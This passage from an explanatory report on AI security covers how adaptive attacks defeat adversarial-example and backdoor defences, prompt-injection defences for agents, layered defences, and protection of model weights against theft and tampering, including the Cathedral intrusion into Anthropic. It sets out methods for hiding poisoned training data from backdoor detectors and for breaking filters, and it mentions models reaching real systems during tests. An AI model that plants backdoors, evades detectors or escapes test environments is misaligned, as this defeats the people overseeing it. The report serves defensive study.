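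If the attacker had to commit to an attack before the company chose a filter, the attacker could never do better than 10 per cent, because the company could pick the filter that worked best against that attack. The two cases differ only in who chooses first.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Researchers first learned this from adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs described earlier, used against image classifiers. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated ten methods for detecting such images. One detector caught 98.5 per cent of altered handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier and detector together, they succeeded every time, and the changes to the images were only about 10 per cent larger on average.

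To make an adversarial example, a white-box attacker can reverse the training procedure, keeping the weights fixed and changing the input x to increase the cost C:

x(new) = x(old) + α ∇ₓC(x(old)).

After each step, the attacker trims the total change so that the image still looks the same to a person.

A defence can stop a gradient-based attack by spoiling the gradient without making the classifier any harder to fool. The attacker is like a climber in fog who finds the way up by feeling the slope underfoot. If someone carves the hillside into broad, flat steps, the climber feels no slope and stops, but the top is still there and someone with a map could easily reach it.

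Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found hidden gradients of this kind in seven of nine defences from a leading conference. They identified three causes and found a way around each:

- **Steps.** Some defences round the input or process it in another way that has no useful slope. The attacker runs the real network to get its answer, but replaces the steps with a smooth ramp when calculating the gradient.
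- **Randomness.** Some defences change each input at random, so the gradient from a single run is misleading. The attacker averages the gradients from many runs.
- **Long calculations.** Some defences process the input over and over, which makes the gradient vanish or become enormous. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the repeated steps.

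Athalye and colleagues used these methods to defeat six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. One randomised defence had kept an accuracy of 32.8 per cent under the strongest attack its developers tried, and they had dismissed a more thorough attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging gradients, which reduced accuracy to zero.

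The two remaining defences did not hide their gradients. Both used adversarial training, described earlier, with altered images instead of prompts. The better one was still 47 per cent accurate under attack, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove its developers' claims. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still resists attacks in tests. But the method works poorly for large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't protect against kinds of change not covered in training.

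One possible sign of hidden gradients is that a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs and warned that they might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers nevertheless began to treat the list as a conclusive test.

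The same problem can arise with language models. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist prompt injection, describes an automated attack whose score stayed at zero against most of the defended models, so the score could not distinguish nearly successful texts from hopeless ones. The researchers rightly refused to count this as evidence of robustness, since a better scoring method might have given the attack useful feedback.

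Athalye and colleagues also point out that testers should combine their attacks. Suppose one attack works on 40 of 100 images and another works on 50, with 20 images vulnerable to both. A tester who reports only the better attack will report a success rate of 50 per cent, although an attacker who tries both on every image will succeed on 70 per cent.

### Adaptive tests that were too weak

By 2020 nearly all new defences for image classifiers came with some kind of adaptive test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still defeated all 13 defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They used only well-known tools, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried.

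A common mistake in testing defences was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. In other cases, the attack maximised a quantity that had little to do with success, so it would have failed even if it had found the maximum. One defence kept only the largest values in each layer of the network, to make the network's output change abruptly and its gradient useless to attackers.

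The developer of a defence also has little incentive to break it, because the paper is better if their attacks fail. It is hard to know when to stop looking for an attack that works. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own attack.

AI agents have since weakened that conclusion. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents such as Claude Code more than 30 earlier attack methods and a program for measuring success, then left them to invent better ones. The agents developed their attack on unrelated models, but it succeeded every time against a large version of MetaSecAlign, while the best earlier automated method succeeded 82 per cent of the time. Developers can now run a serious adaptive test without hiring an expert attacker, but criminals can also use agents to develop attacks.

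### Hiding poisoned examples from backdoor detectors

Many backdoor detectors examine what happens inside a network. Before choosing an answer, a classifier turns each image into a list of numbers called its internal representation. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to pictures of dogs and labels them as cats. The network recognises real cats by their appearance but the poisoned pictures by the trigger, so the two groups usually have different representations. A defender can look for a separate cluster among the images labelled as cats, delete it and retrain the network.

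Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, removed this difference. Their attacker controls the training, like the outside firm in BadNets. They added a second network, the discriminator, which tries to tell poisoned images from clean ones by their representations. The classifier then trains to minimise

ordinary cost − λ × discriminator's cost,

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. The discriminator's cost rises when it makes mistakes, so the classifier learns both to give the attacker's answers and to make the two groups look alike.

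The spectral signatures filter removes the images with the most unusual representations. After the defender filtered the data and retrained, an ordinary backdoor worked 1.5 per cent of the time, but Tan and Shokri's worked 97.3 per cent of the time. The filter had missed about half of their poisoned images, enough to plant the backdoor again. Against another filter, which looks for clusters, the ordinary backdoor worked 1.9 per cent of the time and Tan and Shokri's worked 96.2 per cent of the time.

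An attacker who supplies only some of the training data can't add a discriminator, but can still blur the clusters. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) did this by putting the trigger on some extra images and leaving the correct labels in place. The network then has to use the rest of the picture as well as the trigger, so the poisoned images' representations become more like those of clean images.

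These extra images also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker uses faint or partial triggers in the training data, varies them from image to image, and saves the full-strength trigger for the attack itself.

The strongest filter in the study, SPECTRE, removed between 96 and 100 per cent of the poisoned images from six ordinary attacks. It removed 6.9 per cent of the poisoned images from one of the two adaptive attacks and none from the other. When the model was retrained on the filtered data, those two backdoors still worked 69.0 and 94.8 per cent of the time. These two attacks used only 150 mislabelled images, with 150 or 300 correctly labelled ones to hide them.

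The disguise has limits. Without a filter, one of the two adaptive backdoors worked 76.5 per cent of the time, compared with 89.0 per cent for the ordinary version. When Qi and colleagues used 1,000 mislabelled images, the filters began to find them again. Neither study tested language models, but both show why the detection rates for Microsoft's scanner, described earlier, are a poor guide to how well it would work against an attacker who has read about it. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured those rates on backdoors that nobody had designed to evade the scanner.

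### Attackers with less time, access or money

Real attackers may be weaker than the ones in these studies. When Nasr and colleagues' search attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a company doesn't need to reveal. People in the competition could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked. Someone who hides an instruction in an email to our company usually won't see the filter's scores or the agent's reasoning and actions.

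That attacker may still be able to practise on other systems. Model Armor is proprietary, but anyone can get the other three filters and many language models. Carlini and Wagner described a method for attackers who know what type of detector a company has but can't examine it. They train a similar detector, find inputs that defeat it, and try those inputs on the real one.

A limit on the number of attempts can also help. When the search succeeded, it typically needed 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, working as a coding agent. Adaptive prompt injections succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If every attempt had an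 independent 4.7 per cent chance, the figure for a hundred would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. The lower real figure suggests that some targets are much harder than others. A company that blocks a sender after one suspicious message would gain a lot, provided it notices the message and the attacker can't switch to another address.

A developer can't claim in a paper that a defence is robust just because it makes attacks slower or more expensive. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues similarly say that a defence which can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics cards isn't secure in the way that encryption is. A company also has to consider whether an attack would be worth the money to the people likely to attempt it. An attack that costs a few thousand dollars may not be worthwhile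 for someone sending spam, though it would be for someone trying to get a large payment past a bank's fraud detector.

In the competition, 11.1 per cent of entries against one version of Gemini succeeded without a defence, and 0.4 per cent succeeded with MELON. An attacker of the same average skill would therefore need nearly 30 times as many attempts to get past MELON. The defence helps much less once somebody publishes a text that works, because other attackers can copy it.

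### Defences that held in 2026

The best models have become much harder to attack since Nasr and colleagues' study. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from a large public competition now work less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

Kurakin and colleagues then built a stronger attacker, a swarm of AI agents that work in teams, share notes and see one another's best attempts. They tested it on 100 simulated tasks, where it tried to make the model take a particular action unrelated to the user's request. The strongest versions of the swarm could reliably trick even models that had seemed robust in the public competition. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were especially vulnerable, although they do well on ordinary tests of ability.

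These tests may overstate the danger to users. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google puts around Gemini, and most of the unwanted actions were harmless, so a model had no reason to refuse them as dangerous. They argue that an attacker could still combine several harmless steps to do harm. They also found that every model became easier to attack as the attacking agents became more capable. A defence that passes an adaptive test this year could therefore fail against more capable attackers next year.

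Defences that don't depend on the model's judgement have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways to stop a model revealing secrets it had been given, using an AI attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. An ordinary program that checked each reply before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This task suits a program because it can look for particular secrets, whereas no comparable program could recognise every piece of bad advice.

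Progent is a program that checks each action an agent proposes against a list of permitted ones. When Narisetty and colleagues tested it on a small open model, it cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. An attack they wrote specifically for Progent succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time. They describe this as one small experiment with a single attack design, and they did not try a stronger attack that uses gradients.

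*APEX* (2026), which also checks an agent's actions before they take effect, reports no successful adaptive attacks on two benchmarks. It omits the adaptive results for a third because the chosen attack barely outperformed the original, fixed attacks. Until others have tried to break APEX and Progent, their results are promising but no better established than those of the 12 defences were before October 2025.

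### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof avoids the problem of who moves first, because it covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including those nobody has invented yet. For image classifiers, the best-known method is randomised smoothing. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If a share p of the noisy copies gets that answer, and p is more than half, no change to the image smaller than

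r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, r is about 0.64. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing each value by the smallest possible step, 1/255, gives a change of about 1.5. Nobody could see this change, but it is more than twice the guaranteed limit. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* confirms that the guarantees are usually too small to cover all invisible changes, and adds that the method takes a lot of computing.

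Attackers can exploit what a proof leaves out. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which Ghiasi and colleagues designed for classifiers with proved guarantees. It makes larger changes to an image than the proof covers, but the image still looks natural, and the classifier gives a wrong answer with a valid guarantee. The guarantee is valid because the proof shows only that small changes won't alter the answer, not that the answer is right.

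*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a different kind of result for agents. It presents a small programming language for them in which every piece of data carries a label recording how far the system trusts it. The main theorem, a computer-checked form of noninterference, is roughly that untrusted data can't influence anything the rules reserve for trusted data, even if the attacker writes all of the untrusted data. It doesn't cover what an attacker might learn from whether the program finishes.

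CaMeL, an earlier system, uses a similar idea. It plans its actions from the user's request before it reads any untrusted text. If an employee asks it to summarise a customer's email and send the summary to a manager, the email can distort the summary but can't change who receives it. Nasr and colleagues left designs like this out of their study because most of their attacks would certainly have failed. They add that such designs suit only some tasks. An agent can't plan everything in advance if the user asks it to do whatever the email requests.

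According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of a benchmark's tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and no attack covered by its threat model succeeded. But CaMeL's developers found ways for information to leak indirectly. CaMeL's guarantees also depend on correct labels. If an employee copies text from a malicious web page into their own request, CaMeL will treat the attacker's instructions as the employee's.

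## What layers of defence add and where they fail together

A defence that a determined attacker can beat may still be useful as one of several. Defence in depth helps less if the attacker can beat the layers one at a time, or if one flaw defeats several of them together.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose our company checks incoming email in three ways before its support assistant reads it, and each check passes 10 per cent of malicious messages. If the checks fail independently, a message that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next. The share that passes all three is then

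0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1 per cent, and an attacker who writes a new message each time should expect to need about 1,000 tries.

An attacker who can find out which check blocked a message needs far fewer. It takes about ten tries to get past the first check. The attacker then keeps the part that worked and varies the rest until the message also gets past the second check, and does the same for the third, which makes about 30 tries in all. With k checks that each pass a share p of attacks, the expected number of tries is 1/pᵏ without this feedback and k/p with it. A fourth check would raise 1,000 to 10,000, but 30 only to 40. (Real attackers may need more than 30, because a change that satisfies one check can upset another.)

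The company should therefore send the same reply, after the same delay, whichever check blocked the message. It can also limit the number of tries. An attacker who can send only 30 messages and gets no feedback has a 3 per cent chance of success. Neither precaution helps much if the attacker can practise on copies of the checks.

A shared flaw can do even more damage. Perhaps all three checks use the same program to extract text from attachments, and this program skips text in one unusual file format. If 5 per cent of malicious messages happen to exploit the flaw, the share that gets through is

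0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051,

so the attacker needs only about 20 tries. Ten more checks that used the same program would leave the share at 5 per cent. And that is the figure for attackers who don't know about the flaw. One who has found it will use it every time.

Most overlaps are less complete than this. For two checks that each pass a share p of attacks, the share that passes both is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

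where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they make exactly the same mistakes. With p at 10 per cent, a correlation of 0.3 raises the share that passes both from 1 to 3.7 per cent. A company can measure this by running the same attacks through both checks and counting those that pass both, which is more useful than knowing each check's detection rate separately. The result holds only for the attacks in the test, though, and an adaptive attacker will look for others.

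Layers can also run on the same machine. One program might check the assistant's inputs, another its outputs and a third its weights, but an attacker with root access to that machine can switch off all of them.

### Different routes to the same goal

The email checks are layers on a single route. An attacker who wants to change the assistant could instead use a software package, another tenant's access to the graphics card or an engineer's login, and would never meet the email checks. If an attacker makes one attempt on each route, with chances of success r₁, r₂ and so on, and these are independent, the chance that at least one attempt works is

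1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…

If an attacker has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting in by email and a 10 per cent chance through a supplier's software, the combined chance is 10.1 per cent. A fourth email check would reduce this to 10.0 per cent, whereas halving the risk from the supplier would reduce it to 5.1 per cent. Companies often add the email check instead, because the team that runs the existing checks knows how to build another and nobody in particular is responsible for the supplier.

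The best-known list of routes to a model's weights comes from a report for the US research organisation RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024). They identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI’s Brain*, a law firm's summary, begins the list with running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials. For each route, Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* explains, the report estimates how feasible the attack would be for different classes of attacker. It then defines five security levels by the attackers that a company could probably stop:

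| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

An advantage of defining the levels by attacker is that a company can't reach one by concentrating its protection in one place. If a criminal syndicate could break in through the payroll software, the company is not at SL3, however well it guards its data centre.

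Two publications have since extended the scheme. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the first version of a detailed standard for the top level. It aims only for a system that "could plausibly thwart" such operations. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that make models better, and sets out 44 attack routes and five security levels of its own. These secrets are harder to guard than weights because they are scattered through code, documents and people's heads, and a thief may learn one from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

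### How Anthropic protects its weights

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company combines its layers of defence. It lists six groups of attacks. Four are alternative ways in: employees' devices, suppliers' software, physical break-ins and cloud servers. The other two are gaining more privileges and copying the weights out, which a thief usually still has to do after getting in. A control on either of these later steps therefore protects against attacks by several routes.

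The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It works because a language model's weights are far larger than its answers. A model with a trillion weights, stored in eight bits each, takes up about a terabyte. A million replies a day of four kilobytes each come to four gigabytes, so a thief who doubled the normal outbound traffic would need 250 days to copy the model. These figures are illustrative, since Anthropic has not published its limits. Anthropic still called the limits preliminary in 2025, but it expects them to become low enough that even an attacker who had thoroughly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights unnoticed.

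Another control is two-person access, which requires any employee who needs the weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. If an attacker deceives both employees, the limit on outbound data still prevents them from copying the weights quickly, and an attacker who gets round that limit still needs access to the weights. An administrator who could change both controls could defeat them, so the company has to divide that power too.

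Anthropic also separates parts of its network, restricts where staff can store weights, and blocks unapproved programs on employees' computers. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep weights on their laptops. Each copy gives attackers a way around the controls in the data centre. Anthropic had more than 100 new controls in 2025, and one of its next steps was to reduce exceptions to them.

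The 2025 protections cover criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. They deliberately exclude the strongest attackers, namely states that specifically target Anthropic and "sophisticated insiders", meaning staff who have access to the systems that process weights or can request it. Two-person access makes theft harder for these attackers too. Anthropic's policy has changed several times since. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company now commits to keeping at least the 2025 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic has written that making its models highly robust against misuse by states would probably be difficult or impossible for one company alone.

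The strongest form of separation is a network with no outside connection. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that this would be feasible within one or two years. By October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it had built a prototype and run its normal work there to measure how much isolation slowed that work. It had put most of its effort into that question rather than into physical security to match, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic has also added the physical security of data centres to its goals because it is building more of its own. This security used to be mainly its cloud providers' responsibility.

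### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral got into Anthropic's internal systems without attacking anything Anthropic had built. Former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. It was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws. The *Washington Post* obtained a draft of Cathedral's report.

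*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026) reports Cathedral's claim that its AI agents found a way into Anthropic's internal systems within 12 hours. By its account, the agents exploited flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales, and reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about advanced models. Cathedral called this a warning to American companies that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations. It says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

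Anthropic confirms that Cathedral reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records. It says nobody reached customers' conversations or its AI systems' code or weights. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break Anthropic's own software. Anthropic also says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it did.

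The two accounts of the timing may both be true, if Cathedral counted its 12 hours from the switch to the supplier's software. Both sides have an interest in how the incident is seen, since Cathedral sells security tools to companies and the government, and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed the report for the *Post*. He thought the problems were significant and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but that nearly every company has trouble securing outside software connected to its systems. Neither side has named the suppliers or the flaws (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

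If Anthropic's account is right, the incident shows how having several possible routes helps an attacker. Anthropic's own software withstood the agents for days, but they bypassed it by another route. The incident is weaker evidence that the layers around the weights work, because the published accounts don't say that the agents tried to reach the weights. Limits on outbound data also do little to protect other kinds of secrets. A Slack message about how to train a better model might be worth a great deal to a competitor, but it contains very little data.

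The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at firms that label Anthropic's data also got in, exploiting a flaw in spring 2026 to get a key to Anthropic's models. They used the models for work outside their assignments, but again nobody took weights. The access stayed open for several weeks until an outsider told Anthropic, which contained the problem within 90 minutes.

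The same contractor platforms had also been running without the filters that block help with biological weapons. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the gap lasted eleven months without Anthropic noticing. So for about two weeks the contractors could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with neither the access control nor the filters working. If the layers failed independently, both would rarely fail at once, but this is more likely on a platform that gets less attention than the main product.

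A missing layer is easy to overlook because the others keep working. If one of our company's three email checks stopped running, ten times as many malicious messages would get through, but the other two would still block 99 per cent. The company can detect such a failure by regularly sending each check a harmless test message that it should block.

### Theft and tampering

Most of the controls described so far aim to stop people copying the weights. A limit on outbound data doesn't stop someone from changing a model, because the change is sent into the company, and it can be as small as the few kilobytes in Costales and colleagues' attack. An attacker who poisons web pages doesn't need access to the weights at all.

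Dave Banerjee, of the think tank IAPS (not the Banerjee of the survey in the first section), argues that developers have neglected this problem. His essay, published by April 2026, credits RAND with a strong framework for keeping weights secret but says no equivalent existed for their integrity, meaning freedom from unauthorised changes. He also describes an attack that bypasses every protection of the training data, in which someone with access to the serving system replaces the approved weights with a poisoned version trained elsewhere.

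The table compares what some common controls do about each problem.

| Control | Theft of weights | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on outbound data | Slows copying | No effect |
| Two-person access to weights | Makes copying harder | Helps if it covers changes as well as reading, but not against poisoned data |
| Encrypted storage | A thief also needs the key | Reveals changes only if it includes an integrity check |
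| Signed checkpoint | No effect | Reveals changes made after signing |
| Regular comparison with a trusted hash | No effect | Reveals later changes, if the attacker can't falsify the check |

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* covers weights that are "stolen or altered". It recommends encryption for both secrecy and integrity, along with access controls and secure backups. RAND lists backups as a way to recover a model, but a backup that the attacker can't change can also serve as a trusted copy to compare the model against.

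Government guidance covers tampering as well. Anthropic says its security programme draws on two NIST documents, a general catalogue of controls and a framework for secure software development. In a 2024 supplement to that framework, written for generative AI, NIST tells developers to protect weights and training data from unauthorised modification as well as access. In 2025 guidance on AI data, US and allied security agencies recommend digital signatures and records of provenance.

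### Signing a model

To sign a model, the publisher calculates a hash of every file in the checkpoint, lists the hashes and signs the list with a secret key. Before loading the model, the user recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. An attacker who changes a weight or swaps the whole model can write a new list but can't sign it. The list has to cover the settings and any code that comes with the weights, since changing those can also change what the model does.

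To cover how the model was made as well, a developer can sign a record at every stage:

record = Sign(key, H(inputs), H(code), H(output)),

where H is the hash function. The training record contains the hashes of the dataset, the training program and the resulting checkpoint. The compression record starts from the hash of that checkpoint and ends with the hash of the compressed model, and so on until the company deploys it. An auditor checks that each stage began with exactly what the previous one produced. Banerjee recommends signed provenance of this kind, together with regular checks of the deployed weights against a reference hash.

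Each stage should have its own key, preferably controlled by different people. If one key signed everything, an attacker who stole it could forge the whole history. As with the infected Red Hat packages, even a perfect chain records only what happened, so a document that was already poisoned when the company first hashed its dataset would pass every later check.

A trustworthy copy of the training data could also help a developer find backdoors. Banerjee suggests running all of it through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. If an attacker planted a backdoor by poisoning the data, the poisoned examples normally contain the trigger, so the developer doesn't have to guess it. This would take at least about a third as much computing as the training did, and the developer has to know roughly what misbehaviour to look for. It also misses backdoors written directly into the weights,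 and Banerjee cites experiments in which a model responded to a trigger that appeared in none of its training examples.

Banerjee considers direct edits to weights a lower priority because they are fairly easy to detect. That seems right for his examples, which damage the whole model and suddenly raise its error rate. But his view is too optimistic for Microsoft's edit to a few dormant neurons, which only a comparison with the original weights reliably exposes. He also suspects that developers in a hurry may skip such checks.

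Signatures on files don't cover changes made to a model in memory. Anthropic's October prototype addresses this by checking that its service's answers come from a particular set of weights. In principle, a company could do this by rerunning a sample of requests on a separate machine with the approved model. It would detect a completely different model almost at once, but a backdoored model might give different answers only when the trigger was present. If the company reran one request in 100, it would have a 1 per cent chance of catching a trigger the attacker used once, and a 63 per cent chance if the attacker used it 100 times.

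While building the prototype, Anthropic also began signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems. So far this has caught one extremely rare, harmless glitch. This suggests that the check can detect a small change, but not that it would stop someone who had stolen the signing key.

### The case against more layers

Every layer costs money and slows people down. In 2025, 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked on security or closely related tasks. At a company with 40 employees, the same share would be about two people. They could easily spend all their time maintaining the tools they already have, leaving none for updating the payroll software.

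False alarms add up too. If each of three checks wrongly blocks 2 per cent of honest messages, independently of the others, together they block

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9 per cent.

If the company blocked a message only when at least two checks flagged it, wrongly blocked messages would fall to about 0.1 per cent, but the share of malicious messages that got through would rise from 0.1 to 2.8 per cent. False alarms can also overload the staff who investigate them. A monitor that wrongly flags one event in 1,000 produces 1,000 false alarms from a million events, and an exhausted analyst may dismiss the real one among them. Good signals, such as the count of corrected memory errors on a graphics card, help little if nobody has time to read them.

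A new layer of defence is also new software that attackers can target. Suppose a scanner cuts the chance of a successful attack from 2 to 1 per cent, but itself has a 1.5 per cent chance of letting an attacker in. The total risk rises to about 2.5 per cent. Users of Trivy, a security scanner, had this problem in March 2026.

Separate layers may depend on the same supplier. Two filters from different vendors could both send text to one commercial language model, and both would fail if that model stopped working. A supplier's mistake can also undo a company's precautions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models got into real computer systems during tests, and traces them to a supplier's misconfigured test environment.

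AI developers face an unusual risk of layers failing together, because they increasingly use their own models as defences. In 2025 Anthropic's filters for weapons-related content were fine-tuned language models, and Claude helped to review routine code changes. The company now plans to have AI analyse records of all its critical development work. If an attacker planted a backdoor in a model that several of these layers relied on, a single trigger could make them all fail. Using models from different developers would reduce this risk but add more suppliers. The two-person rule can fail in a similar way, because each approver may read less carefully when somebody else is also checking.

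This suggests that a company should next work on the attack route it defends least well, and prefer new layers that fail for different reasons from the ones it has. It does not imply that one layer is better than three.

### Measuring a whole system

There is very little published evidence on how well complete sets of layers work. RAND's levels are based on estimates of what different attackers could do. Anthropic's 2025 report describes its controls and mentions simulated attacks by outside experts, but doesn't give a figure for how often those attacks reached the weights. Companies have some reason to keep such figures secret, since attackers could use them to decide where to start.

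Tests of single layers are more common. In 2026 Anthropic compared an automated attacker with the people who had entered its bounties for defeating its biological weapons filters. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the automated attacker matched the best human entry once and beat it the other 23 times. It took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the bounties. This makes it much faster to find out how good a filter is, but it doesn't show what other defences an attacker would have to get past, or whether the same trick would work on them.

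Testing the whole system directly is hard because attacks on it should rarely succeed. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, testers would need about 3,000 independent attempts that all fail. No company can stage 3,000 realistic break-ins, and 3,000 runs of one automated attack would mostly repeat the same idea.

Testers can save time by starting partway through an attack. A company might give them an ordinary employee's login and ask them to reach the weights, then give them access to the weights and ask them to copy the files out. Multiplying the success rates of the stages gives an estimate for the full attack only if the layers fail independently, and testing the stages separately can't show whether they do. A few complete attempts are still worthwhile, especially if the testers can choose their own way in.
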